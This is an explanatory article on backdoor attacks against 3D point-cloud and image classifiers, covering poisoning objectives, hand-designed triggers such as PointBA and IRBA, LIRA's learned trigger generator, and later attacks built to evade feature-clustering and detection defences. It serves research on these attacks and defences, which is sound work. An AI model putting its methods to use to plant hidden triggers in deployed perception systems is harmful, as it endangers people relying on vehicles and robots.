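# Learned and adversarially optimised backdoor triggers for 3D models

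## Backdoors in 3D models and the first fixed triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a machine-learning model during training. The model works as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular change, called the trigger, it returns an answer that the attacker chose in advance. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the attack on image classifiers, first on handwritten digits and then on US street signs. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended it to 3D models, which are neural networks that take three-dimensional shapes as input. Self-driving cars and robots use networks of this kind to recognise objects around them. In one example from the paper, the backdoored network classifies a car as a plant when the car is tilted slightly upwards.

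Most early 3D triggers were fixed, meaning that a researcher chose the shape, size or angle by hand before training began and did not change it afterwards. Later work instead used learned triggers, which an optimisation procedure finds. Researchers still use fixed triggers as baselines for evaluating learned ones.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker picks a small share of the training samples, applies the trigger to each of them and changes their labels to a target label. Whoever trains a classifier on the result then minimises the following sum:

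$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(X,y)\in D_c} L\big(f_\theta(X),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{(X,y)\in D_b} L\big(f_\theta(G(X)),\,t\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. $D_c$ contains the clean samples and $D_b$ the samples that the attacker selected. The function $G$ applies the trigger, and $t$ is the target label. The training code does not separate the two sums, so a user who unknowingly trains on poisoned data minimises both. The poisoned samples come from many classes and have little in common except the trigger, so the easiest way to lower the second sum is to learn to respond to the trigger. The clean samples train the network to do its ordinary task.

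Bian, Tian and Liu (2024), in *iBA*, found some support for this account when they mapped which parts of a shape drive a backdoored classifier's decision. In one test, the triggered input was a bed and the target label was also "bed". The map highlighted the trigger, not the bed's own features, although those features would have led to the same label.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the image literature, give a more general objective that also covers learned triggers. With $\tau$ for the trigger and $T$ for the set of triggers under consideration, it reads:

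$$\min_{\tau\in T,\ \theta}\ R_s(\theta)+\lambda_1 R_b(\theta,\tau)+\lambda_2 R_p(\tau)$$

$R_s$ is the error rate on clean samples, $R_b$ is the share of triggered samples that do not receive the target label, and $R_p$ is the share of triggered samples that a person or a program can detect. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of $R_b$ and $R_p$ to the attacker. For a fixed trigger, $T$ has one member, so the attacker optimises only the network's weights. BadNets is an example, with $\lambda_2 = 0$. For a learned trigger, $T$ has many members, and the attacker can search it at the same time as the weights or separately. Error rates change in jumps, so in practice attackers replace them with a differentiable loss.

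Most 3D experiments use the same few datasets. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed models of man-made objects in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. ShapeNetPart contains 16,881 shapes in 16 categories, of which the backdoor papers use 12,128 for training and 2,874 for testing. Many papers also report results on ModelNet10, a ten-class subset of ModelNet40. Most attacks send every triggered input to a single target class, as *STONE* (2025) notes. By convention, that class is "toilet" in ModelNet40, "lamp" in ShapeNetPart and "table" in ModelNet10.

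The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that carry the trigger. Bian and colleagues use a rate of 0.02, which is about 197 shapes on ModelNet40. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses 0.1, or about 984 shapes. A lower rate leaves fewer poisoned samples for an inspector to find, but it also gives the network fewer examples to learn the trigger from.

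The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Papers differ slightly on which inputs to count. Gao and colleagues count only shapes from outside the target class, whereas the formula in *PointBA* averages over the whole test distribution. Tables make up 9.8% of ModelNet10, so if "table" is the target label, a clean network that recognised every table would have an ASR of nearly 10% under the *PointBA* formula. This difference matters when a defence has reduced the ASR to 10 or 15%, but hardly at all when the ASR is near 100%.

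Benign accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on clean test inputs. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of a cleanly trained network. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a clean PointNet scored 89.1% on ModelNet40 and a backdoored one scored 87.1%. A user without a clean model for comparison would be unlikely to notice this difference.

### Point clouds and why image patches do not carry over

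A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D points that represents the surface of an object or scene. Laser scanners produce point clouds directly, and researchers also sample them from computer models, typically 1,024 points per object. A computer stores the cloud as a table with one row per point and three columns for the coordinates. Shuffling the rows does not change the shape.

This is awkward for a conventional image network, which relies on each pixel having a fixed place in a grid. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, got round the difficulty with a function of this form:

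$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\})=\gamma\Big(\max_{i}\,h(x_i)\Big)$$

The same small network $h$ turns each point into a long list of features. For each feature, the model keeps the largest value across all points, and a second network $\gamma$ classifies the resulting list. The order of the points does not affect the maximum, so it does not affect the classification either. Qi and colleagues compared this with other ways of handling unordered input on ModelNet40. A plain network that received the points as an unsorted table reached 24.2% accuracy, and sorting the points first raised that to 45.0%. A recurrent network, which takes the points one after another, reached 78.5%. Average pooling reached 83.8%, and taking the maximum reached 87.1%.

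Because PointNet takes the maximum of each feature over all points, at most one point per feature determines the outcome, and removing all the others would not change it. This makes a clean model fairly tolerant of missing points. It also means an attacker can change a backdoored model's classification by adding a handful of points, provided that training has made $h$ give those points the largest values on some features.

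PointNet processes each point separately before taking the maximum, so it misses local structure. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by applying small PointNets to overlapping neighbourhoods and then to neighbourhoods of neighbourhoods. It spaced the neighbourhoods evenly using farthest point sampling, which starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already selected. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which links each point to its nearest neighbours. DGCNN computes features from the point's own position and the offset to each neighbour, then takes the maximum over the neighbours. It redraws the links at every layer according to feature similarity, so two wings of an aeroplane can become neighbours even though they are far apart in space. As with PointNet, the order of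 the points does not affect the output of either network. Both networks capture finer geometry than PointNet, so a trigger that works on one of the three may work less well on another.

In an image, the simplest trigger is a small patch that overwrites the pixels in one corner. A point cloud has no equivalent, because the same row of the table may describe a chair leg in one file and the seat in the next, and an ordinary point has only a position, with no brightness or colour. The attacker can therefore add, replace or move points. Meshes restrict the choice further because they join their points into a surface of small polygons. Fan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Be Careful with Rotation*, point out that attaching a patch to a mesh may break the closed, connected surface that many mesh networks require.

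### Measuring the change to a shape

A trigger that anyone can see is of limited use, so papers report how far the triggered shape departs from the original. The common measure is the Chamfer distance, which *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction* (2016) brought into this field as a training loss. For each point in one cloud it takes the nearest point in the other, averages the distances, and then does the same in the opposite direction. The survey *3D Shape Generation* (2025) gives it in the usual squared form:

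$$CD(P,Q)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q}\|p-q\|^2+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P}\|q-p\|^2$$

Strictly speaking this is not a distance, because it violates the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour through a third shape can never be shorter than the direct route). The more practical trouble is that an average hides exceptions. Suppose that one point out of 1,024 moves to a place 0.5 away from everything else. It adds about 0.00024 to the Chamfer distance, although the stray point would be plain to see. For this reason *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) pairs the Chamfer distance with the Hausdorff distance, which keeps the largest nearest-neighbour distance instead of the average:

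$$HD(P,Q)=\max\Big\{\max_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q}\|p-q\|,\ \max_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P}\|q-p\|\Big\}$$

In the example, the Hausdorff distance is 0.5. A cluster of twenty stray points at the same distance would also increase the Chamfer distance, by about 0.005.

Papers calculate Hausdorff and Chamfer distances differently, which makes comparisons between them risky. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018), for example, measures only from the altered cloud to the original and squares the Hausdorff distance. Papers also scale shapes differently, with *PointBA* fitting each shape into a cube of side 1 and *iBA* into a cube of side 2. Doubling a shape's size doubles its Hausdorff distance and quadruples a squared Chamfer distance without changing how the trigger looks.

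### The hand-designed triggers

In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) review the 3D triggers published since 2021. These include inserted points, rotations, smooth deformations, changes to a shape's frequency components and changes to extra data such as reflection intensity. The four designs below use inserted points, rotations or deformations.

Li and colleagues wrote their two triggers as cases of one formula:

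$$G(X)=(I-\mathrm{Diag}(\delta))\,XA+\mathrm{Diag}(\delta)\,B$$

$X$ is the table of points, and $A$ is a 3×3 matrix that transforms all of them. $\delta$ is a vector of zeros and ones that marks the rows to replace, and $B$ contains the replacements.

PointBA-I leaves the object where it is ($A$ is the identity) and replaces some of its points with a small sphere nearby. In the main experiments, the sphere has radius 0.05 and is centred at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), near one corner of the unit cube. The sphere uses at most 5% of the points, or 51 of 1,024. The idea comes from real scans, in which a second object often stands close to the one of interest. Li and colleagues varied the sphere's size and position at random and found that the attack still worked, so the network does not depend on one exact pattern. The original paper calls the attack PointPBA-I, and later papers shorten the name.

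PointBA-O rotates the whole object by 10 degrees about the vertical axis and replaces no points. A point at distance $r$ from the axis moves a straight-line distance of $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. For $r=0.5$ and $\theta=10°$ this is $2\times0.5\times\sin 5°\approx0.087$. That is large compared with the fine perturbations of later attacks, but the trigger is hard to see because the shape stays intact and objects naturally stand at many angles. The Chamfer distance also understates the movement, since a rotated point often lands near another point of the original surface. For a round vase turned about its own axis, the Chamfer distance is very small. In tests by Li and colleagues, even a rotation of about 5 degrees was enough for a high success rate.

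The same paper contains a clean-label attack, PointCBA, which modifies only samples that already belong to the target class and so leaves their labels correct. However, the network can classify such samples from their ordinary features without learning the trigger. Li and colleagues therefore rotated each poisoned sample by up to 25 degrees, with the angle optimised to move its features away from those of the rest of its class, and then added the sphere. Against PointNet++ on ModelNet10, the success rate was 23.8% without rotation, 40.2% with random rotations and 53.8% with optimised ones. PointCBA still has a fixed trigger, because the optimisation affects only the training samples and the attacker adds the same sphere as before at test time.

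Fan and colleagues' NRBdoor multiplies every point by a matrix $R_n=I+N$, where $I$ is the identity and $N$ is a small amount of noise. Unlike a true rotation, this matrix can shear and stretch the shape slightly, which makes the trigger an affine change. For instance, an entry of 0.1 linking the first coordinate to the second shifts each point's first coordinate by a tenth of its second. The change moves points without breaking the links between them, so it works on meshes as well as point clouds. The noise was necessary on meshes. Ten random pure rotations had an average success rate of 8.26% on the mesh network MeshCNN, where NRBdoor reached 100%.

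NRBdoor selects its trigger through a small random search, so it is not entirely hand-designed. Fan and colleagues fix the total amount of noise and distribute it over the nine entries of the matrix in steps of 0.1. They generate 20 random candidates, train the victim briefly on data poisoned with some of them, and keep the best performer. Using five rounds of this selection instead of one raised the success rate from 85% to 100% in one setting. The search is much simpler than the gradient-based optimisation used for later triggers. It also needs the victim network to score candidates, although the paper assumes an attacker who can alter only the data. In practice, such an attacker would have to train a substitute for the victim, known as a surrogate model.

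IRBA, from Gao and colleagues, is the most elaborate of the four. They designed it because outlier filters remove the sphere of PointBA-I and random rotations during training mask the rotation of PointBA-O. The attack first picks 16 anchor points on the shape by farthest point sampling. Around each anchor $a_j$ it rotates the whole cloud by 5 degrees about all three axes ($R$) and enlarges it by a factor of five ($S$). This produces 16 versions of every point $x$:

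$$T(x,a_j)=RS(x-a_j)+a_j$$

The final position of the point is a weighted average of these versions. The weights $w_j(x)$ follow a Gaussian curve, so that nearby anchors count for more, and they sum to one. Because all anchors share the same $R$ and $S$, the average simplifies to

$$\hat{x}=\bar a(x)+RS\big(x-\bar a(x)\big),\qquad \bar a(x)=\sum_j w_j(x)\,a_j$$

Each point turns and stretches about its own local centre, which shifts gradually across the surface. Bian and colleagues, who reproduced the attack, rescale the shape after the fivefold enlargement, so what remains is mainly the unevenness of the stretching. In the simplified formula, a very wide Gaussian gives all anchors equal weight, so the local centre is the same everywhere and the deformation reduces to one ordinary rotation and enlargement. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that a wider Gaussian lowered both the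 Chamfer distance and the success rate.

They also asked 20 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that samples had been tampered with. Shapes with the sphere scored 4.8 or 4.9 on average, depending on the dataset. The rotation scored between 1.7 and 2.8, and IRBA between 1.4 and 2.4.

IRBA is a sample-specific trigger. Its anchors depend on the shape and on a random starting point, so two chairs are deformed differently. It is not a learned trigger, because Gao and colleagues set the angle, the scale, the number of anchors and the width of the Gaussian by hand rather than optimising them to fool a network. Bian and colleagues' comparison accordingly classes IRBA as sample-specific but not data-driven. A trigger can also be learned without being sample-specific, as when an optimiser finds one perturbation to apply to every input. If a trigger with both properties gets past a defence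 that stops a fixed sphere, it may be unclear which property is responsible. IRBA is a useful comparison because it varies between inputs without being learned.

### Two kinds of attacker

An attacker's options depend on how the victim model, the one that ends up with the backdoor, is produced. A data-poisoning attacker can only alter part of the training data, typically by posting a poisoned dataset online for others to download. This attacker does not know which network the user will train, and cannot stop the user from filtering the points or randomly rotating the shapes beforehand. The trigger has to survive these changes and still be easy for an unknown network to learn. PointBA, IRBA and iBA all work under these conditions, and NRBdoor does in theory.

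A training-control attacker trains the victim model and then hands it over. Gu and colleagues warned that companies face this risk when they outsource training to a cloud provider or start from somebody else's pre-trained model. In 3D, Yang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker in their attack on autoencoders, networks that compress a shape and rebuild it. Their attacker chooses the poisoned samples, the trigger and the target shape, and can also modify the training procedure. Modifying the training procedure lets an attacker adjust the trigger and the network to each other while both are still changing.

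The survey by Li and colleagues ranks these situations by the attacker's power. Anything that works through poisoned data alone also works for someone who controls training, but the reverse does not hold. The defender has fewer options as the attacker gains control. A user who holds the dataset can clean it and decide how to train, while one who receives a finished model can only inspect it, retrain it a little or filter its inputs. A success rate of 99% under training control is therefore a weaker result than the same rate from data poisoning, and listing the two side by side without saying so makes the attack that needs more control look better than it is.

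LIRA and AdvDoor, the two methods that shaped later work on learned triggers, are both image methods. Bian and colleagues cite them as data-driven attacks that use adversarial techniques to make triggers stronger, and describe data-driven methods as more flexible than manual design. They present iBA as a data-driven attack for point clouds, but name two other image attacks as their direct motivation, Input-Aware and SSBA, which use a neural network to produce a different trigger for each image.

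## LIRA: training the trigger generator together with the victim

In most backdoor attacks before 2021, the attacker first designed a trigger, then trained the victim model to respond to it. *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) combined these steps. The attacker trains two neural networks together, a victim image classifier and a trigger generator that adds faint noise to an image. The noise differs from image to image, so the trigger is sample-specific as well as learned.

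Doan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training, because the generator learns from the victim's gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would alter the loss. Other researchers later applied the scheme to point clouds, changing the shape instead of adding pixel noise.

Doan and colleagues describe LIRA as the first method to learn both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier. This claim needs some qualification, because the Input-Aware attack of 2020 already had a trigger generator (*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, 2022). In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) list both methods among the attacks that can learn the trigger and the model weights jointly. They add that Input-Aware can damage images badly because it does not control how far the triggered image departs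 from the original. LIRA sets a strict limit on that distance.

### The constrained problem

Let $x$ be an image with correct label $y$, and let $\eta(y)$ be the label the attacker wants when $x$ carries the trigger. In an all-to-one attack, $\eta(y)$ is the same target label for every image. In an all-to-all attack, it is the class after $y$, and the last class maps to the first.

The victim is $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The trigger generator $G_\xi$ does the job of $G$ in the ordinary poisoning objective, except that it has trainable weights $\xi$:

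$$G_\xi(x)=x+g_\xi(x),\qquad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } x$$

Here $g_\xi$ is the network that computes the noise. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in the noise, so no pixel value can change by more than $\varepsilon$. The full problem is then

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,L\big(f_\theta(G_{\xi^*(\theta)}(x_i)),\eta(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

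$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\xi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(G_\xi(x_i)),\eta(y_i)\big)\quad\text{and the bound }\varepsilon$$

$N$ is the number of training images and $L$ is the loss. In the first line, the $\alpha$ term is the clean loss and the $\beta$ term is the backdoor loss. The second line defines $\xi^*(\theta)$ as the generator weights that give the lowest backdoor loss for a victim with weights $\theta$. The problem is bilevel, meaning that one minimisation is nested inside another, because the best generator depends on the victim's weights.

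The general objective in Li and colleagues' survey treats visibility as a penalty that the attacker can trade against success. LIRA replaces the penalty with a hard limit. One way to enforce such a limit is to end the noise network with a tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1, and multiply the result by $\varepsilon$. LIRA's network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is a small autoencoder that ends in a tanh. For the other datasets, LIRA uses a U-Net, a larger network with shortcuts between its compressing and expanding halves. Doan and colleagues saw little difference in performance between the two designs.

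The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also mattered little. A larger $\alpha$ made the victim reach its final clean accuracy sooner, and a larger $\beta$ did the same for the backdoor, but the final results did not change. Doan and colleagues therefore set both to 0.5.

This problem has no poisoning rate, because every training image appears in both sums, once clean and once with noise. Wang, Li and Wong (2026) therefore left LIRA out of the main comparison of poisoning attacks in *DSA* and reported its results in an appendix.

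### The algorithm step by step

An exact solution would require training a new generator to completion after every change to the victim. LIRA's algorithm approximates this with two copies of the generator. A frozen copy, with weights $\xi$, produces the triggered images on which the victim trains. A working copy, with weights $\hat\xi$, starts out identical and keeps learning in the background. In Stage I, the attacker draws a small batch of images and carries out three updates:

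1. **A provisional step for the victim.** The attacker computes what the victim's weights would be after one training step on clean images and on images from the working copy:
$$\hat\theta=\theta-\gamma_f\nabla_\theta\big[\alpha L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta L(f_\theta(G_{\hat\xi}(x)),\eta(y))\big]$$
2. **A step for the working copy.** The attacker adjusts it to lower the backdoor loss of the provisional victim:
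$$\hat\xi\leftarrow\hat\xi-\gamma_G\nabla_{\hat\xi}L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(G_{\hat\xi}(x)),\eta(y)\big)$$
3. **The real step for the victim.** The attacker discards $\hat\theta$, goes back to $\theta$, and takes one step on clean images and on images from the frozen copy:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma_f\nabla_\theta\big[\alpha L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta L(f_\theta(G_{\xi}(x)),\eta(y))\big]$$

The learning rates $\gamma_f$ and $\gamma_G$ set the size of each step. After $k$ batches, the attacker overwrites the frozen copy with the working copy and starts another round. Stage I lasts $m$ rounds.

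The provisional step lets the generator train against a victim that has already trained on the newest noise, rather than only on noise from the previous round.

In Stage II, the attacker freezes the generator and continues training the victim with the same weighted sum of clean and backdoor loss until the victim's clean accuracy matches that of an ordinary model.

*Supplementary Materials for LIRA* (2021) gives the training settings. Each round lasts one epoch, or one pass through the training data. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is 391 batches of up to 128 images. Stage I takes 50 rounds of the 1,000-epoch training run, which leaves 950 epochs for Stage II. The victim's learning rate starts at 0.01, and the generator's is 0.001.

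The trigger is therefore fixed after 5% of the training run. For the other 95%, the victim learns to recognise the output of an unchanging function, as it would in an attack with a trigger designed in advance. It is unclear how much the joint stage contributes, because Doan and colleagues did not run the obvious control of training a generator against a separate, already trained classifier and then using it on a fresh victim in Stage II. Their comparison with an earlier attack does not isolate the joint stage's contribution, because the two attacks also use different kinds of trigger.

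### Why rapid alternation fails, and how far LIRA resembles a GAN

A simpler algorithm would update the victim and the generator in turn after every batch. Doan and colleagues argue that this either slows training or leaves it stuck in a poor solution. Each generator update changes the victim's training data, so the victim keeps adjusting its decision boundary to fit the new triggered images. These adjustments can undo what it has learned about clean images. Freezing the generator for $k$ batches gives the victim time to adapt to the current triggers.

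With freezing, the victim reached normal clean accuracy within several epochs on MNIST but still fell short on the other datasets. Doan and colleagues point out that even an ordinary classifier needs several hundred epochs on those datasets, compared with two or three on MNIST, so Stage II gives the victim more training time.

They compare this process to the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates samples and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The comparison fits the training schedule, since in both cases two networks take turns and each learns while the other keeps changing, but it fits the objective much less well.

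In a GAN, the fabricating network succeeds when the other network fails. In LIRA, both networks lower the backdoor loss. Write $A(\theta)$ for the clean loss and $B(\theta,\xi)$ for the backdoor loss. Because $A$ does not depend on the generator, the inner minimisation can move to the front:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\alpha A(\theta)+\beta\min_\xi B(\theta,\xi)\Big]=\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\Big[\alpha A(\theta)+\beta B(\theta,\xi)\Big]$$

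The bilevel problem is thus equivalent to minimising a single sum over both sets of weights. Unlike a GAN's objective, this sum has no term that one network is trained to increase and the other to decrease.

The only conflict is over clean accuracy. The victim has to give different labels to $x$ and $x+g_\xi(x)$, although the two images are almost identical. The generator's loss does not include clean images, so a generator update can move the triggered images to where the victim can give them the target label only by shifting its decision boundary across nearby clean images. This raises $A$.

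A generator update that lowers the backdoor loss makes triggered images easier for the current victim to classify as the target label, although the paper remarks that such an update amounts to adding "more difficult" poisoned samples to the training set. If anything, the update makes clean images harder to classify.

Doan and colleagues describe one failure in which the backdoor loss quickly drops to zero and the victim then makes little progress on clean images. They do not fully explain why, and the cause is not obvious, because a backdoor loss near zero contributes almost no gradient. Perhaps the generator and victim have by then reached a solution where most improvements on clean images would disturb the backdoor.

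### Attack results in 2021

The main competing attack at the time was WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran, which uses a fixed trigger that slightly warps the whole image. Doan and colleagues compared the two attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). The table gives success rates, with LIRA's clean accuracy in the last column.

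| Dataset | WaNet, all-to-one | LIRA, all-to-one | WaNet, all-to-all | LIRA, all-to-all | LIRA, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 100% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 100% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| GTSRB | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99% | 100% | 58% | 59% | 58% |

In the all-to-one setting, WaNet's attack success rate was already close to 100%. LIRA reached 100% with a much fainter trigger. Earlier attempts to hide triggers with adversarial techniques had made attacks less effective. Doan and colleagues cite one such attack whose success rate on MNIST was under 75% for the digit 3 and under 70% for the digit 2.

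The 59% success rate on Tiny ImageNet is low but close to the best possible result. In an all-to-all attack, the target output depends on the true class, so the trigger generator and victim together have to identify that class before the victim can output the next one. A victim that classifies 58% of clean images correctly can hardly do much better on triggered ones. Wu and colleagues report 57.8% for a similar network trained normally on this dataset. On all four datasets, LIRA's all-to-all success is within one percentage point of its clean accuracy.

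WaNet's 58% is near the same ceiling, so the one-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is weak evidence of which attack is better. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a point on each figure. The four-point gap on MNIST is stronger evidence.

LIRA also got past the detection methods Neural Cleanse and STRIP in the original tests, and heat maps from the visualisation tool Grad-CAM looked almost the same for clean and triggered images.

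### The human inspection test

To test whether people could see the trigger, Doan and colleagues picked 25 traffic-sign images at random and made a triggered version of each. They explained to 40 people how the attack worked and what to look for, then showed them all 50 images and asked which were genuine. They did this for five attacks, collecting 2,000 answers for each. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers, so guessing would give about 50%.

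The fooling rate was 50.4% for LIRA and 28.0% for WaNet. It was much lower for three older attacks, at 7.4% for a visible patch, 5.7% for a blended pattern and 7.7% for an artificial reflection.

With LIRA, participants accepted 60.8% of the triggered images and 60.0% of the clean ones as genuine, so they answered "genuine" at almost the same rate whether or not the trigger was there. With WaNet, they accepted 38.6% of the triggered images and 82.6% of the clean ones, so they could clearly see a difference.

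Traffic signs may have put WaNet at a disadvantage. Doan and colleagues note that WaNet's distortion leaves round signs not quite round, and a viewer who knows this can check the outline. A photograph of an animal or a landscape has fewer exact shapes to check. LIRA's result depends less on the choice of image because its noise is so faint.

### A trigger close to the limit of an image file

The noise bound in these experiments was $\varepsilon=0.005$. Doan and colleagues describe the noise as between a thousandth and a two-hundredth of the input, which fits pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale the bound is $0.005\times255\approx1.3$ levels. If the software instead scaled pixels from −1 to 1, as is common, the bound would be about 0.6 of a level.

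Saving a triggered image to such a file rounds every value to a whole number. On the 0-to-1 scale, a change of less than 0.5 levels disappears and a change of 0.5 to 1.3 levels becomes exactly one level, so the noise becomes a pattern of −1, 0 and +1. Some of the noise survives, but the victim never trained on this coarser version.

Rounding is a more serious problem at smaller bounds. The supplement reports nearly optimal results at $\varepsilon=0.002$, or 0.51 of a level, where rounding would remove almost all of the noise. The main paper reports no significant difference in performance for bounds between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.001, the noise never exceeds 0.26 of a level, so rounding would turn the triggered image back into the clean one, and no classifier can give two labels to the same input. If the clean images start at whole levels, success at that bound must depend on fractional pixel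 values, which an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store. An attacker would therefore have to pass numbers directly to the model rather than upload a photograph.

Nobody appears to have tested LIRA on rounded images. Doan and colleagues report no such experiment in the paper or its supplement. Ordinary screens also display whole levels, so they may have unintentionally rounded the images in the inspection test. In that case, the participants judged slightly different images from the ones that fooled the classifier.

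Other researchers have taken rounding into account. *L-RED* (2020), a study of how to detect faint triggers, allowed only whole levels in its experiments and used a pattern that shifted one pixel in every 2×2 block by two levels. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong et al., 2022) used a trigger that changes fewer than 1% of an image's pixels, each by a magnitude of 1, and still had a success rate close to 100%. Very small whole-number changes can evidently serve as a trigger, so rounding need not defeat LIRA at $\varepsilon=0.005$. The attacker could round the triggered images during Stage II, so that the victim trains on the same version it will later receive. This would not help at $\varepsilon=0.001$, because rounding would erase the trigger.

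Rounding is less of a concern for point clouds, because files usually store coordinates with several decimal places.

### Successors that also hide the trigger inside the model

LIRA limits how much the trigger changes the image, but not how much it changes the victim's internal features, which are the numbers its hidden layers compute from the image. Some defences look for backdoors by collecting these features for many inputs and checking whether the features of inputs with the same label form two separate groups, one clean and one triggered.

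Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, extended LIRA to evade such checks. Their attack, the Wasserstein Backdoor, keeps the victim's objective and adds a term to the generator's:

$$\xi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\xi\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(G_\xi(x_i)),\eta(y_i)\big)+R_\phi(F_c,F_b)$$

$F_c$ and $F_b$ are the sets of features that the victim computes from clean and triggered images, normally at the last layer before the output. $R_\phi$ is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to cover the other.

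This distance is hard to compute for features with hundreds of dimensions but easy on a line, where you can sort both sets and compare them in order. A common shortcut is to project the features onto many random lines, typically 1,000 to 10,000, and combine the results. Doan and colleagues use only one line per class, taking its direction from the weights of the victim's output layer. These directions decide the classification, so they are likely to reveal a difference between clean and triggered features. For CIFAR-10, however, this gives only ten lines in a 512-dimensional space. The features could match along all ten and still differ in other directions, which a defence might detect.

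The extra term, $R_\phi$, appears only in the generator's loss, so the two networks no longer minimise one shared sum. Doan and colleagues call the training of the Wasserstein Backdoor an adversarial game, a description that fits it better than it fits LIRA. They kept the two-stage schedule because alternating updates again left clean accuracy too low on every dataset except MNIST.

Other attacks had the same aim. In *DEFEAT*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier work for making triggers hard to see while ignoring the abnormal traces they leave in the model's hidden layers. Their attack constrained those layers as well. Zhong's team forced the features of triggered inputs to mix with those of clean ones. They report that their attack lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but that most existing attacks are about equally effective by such measures.

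*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) measured the separation of features with the adjusted Rand index. A value of 1 means that a clustering program recovers the true groups perfectly, and a value near 0 means that it does no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, the index was 0.99 for WaNet and 0.48 for the new attack, whose success rate was 100%. On Tiny ImageNet, the index was 1.00 for WaNet and 0.40 for the new attack, but the new attack's success rate was also lower, at 94% against WaNet's 99%. At 0.40, clustering still separates the groups far better than chance.

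The later attack steers each triggered image towards a point in feature space that blends two classes but lies close to one of them. A nearby point requires a smaller change to the image. On CIFAR-10, the size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) was 1.28, compared with 2.90 when the point was not chosen this way. LIRA's noise is much smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if each changes by at most 0.005, this size cannot exceed $0.005\times\sqrt{3072}\approx0.28$, assuming the same pixel scale. But LIRA's attacker trains the whole victim, whereas the later attack alters only a small part of the model's parameters.

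### Later independent results

Two groups re-ran LIRA as a baseline in 2026. Miah and Bi (2026) were testing a defence in *Lite-BD*, and Wang and colleagues were testing a new attack. The table compares their results with the original all-to-one figures, giving clean accuracy first and success rate second.

| Dataset | Original, 2021 | *Lite-BD*, February 2026 | *DSA*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
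| MNIST | 99% / 100% | – | 98.1% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | 95.2% / 99.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% / 100% | 94.1% / 100% | 88.2% / 95.2% |
| GTSRB | 99% / 100% | 94.8% / 99.7% | 8.1% / 95.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58% / 100% | – | 84.1% / 100% |

The success rate is consistently high, but clean accuracy varies more, although the groups used different networks for some datasets, including a much larger one for Tiny ImageNet in the May re-run. The 8.1% clean accuracy on GTSRB is probably not a misprint for 98.1%, because after three defences that retrain the model on clean images, LIRA's victim reached only 39% to 58%, while models backdoored by other attacks stayed at around 90%. The victim had probably failed to learn the ordinary task. Stage II is meant to prevent this failure, which a user would notice at once.

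The re-runs also showed that retraining the victim on clean images weakens LIRA's backdoor, which the original tests had not tried. Doan and colleagues had removed neurons from the victim, starting with those least active on clean images, and found that the backdoor lasted as long as clean accuracy did. Wang and colleagues retrained the victim on a clean set 2% of the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, this cut LIRA's success rate from 95.2% to between 2.9% and 9.6%, depending on the defence, but also cut clean accuracy from 88.2% to between 72.4% and 82.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, one of the three defences cut the success rate to 0.4% but left clean accuracy at 5.8%. The other two kept clean accuracy at about 75%, with success rates of 1.8% and 10.7%.

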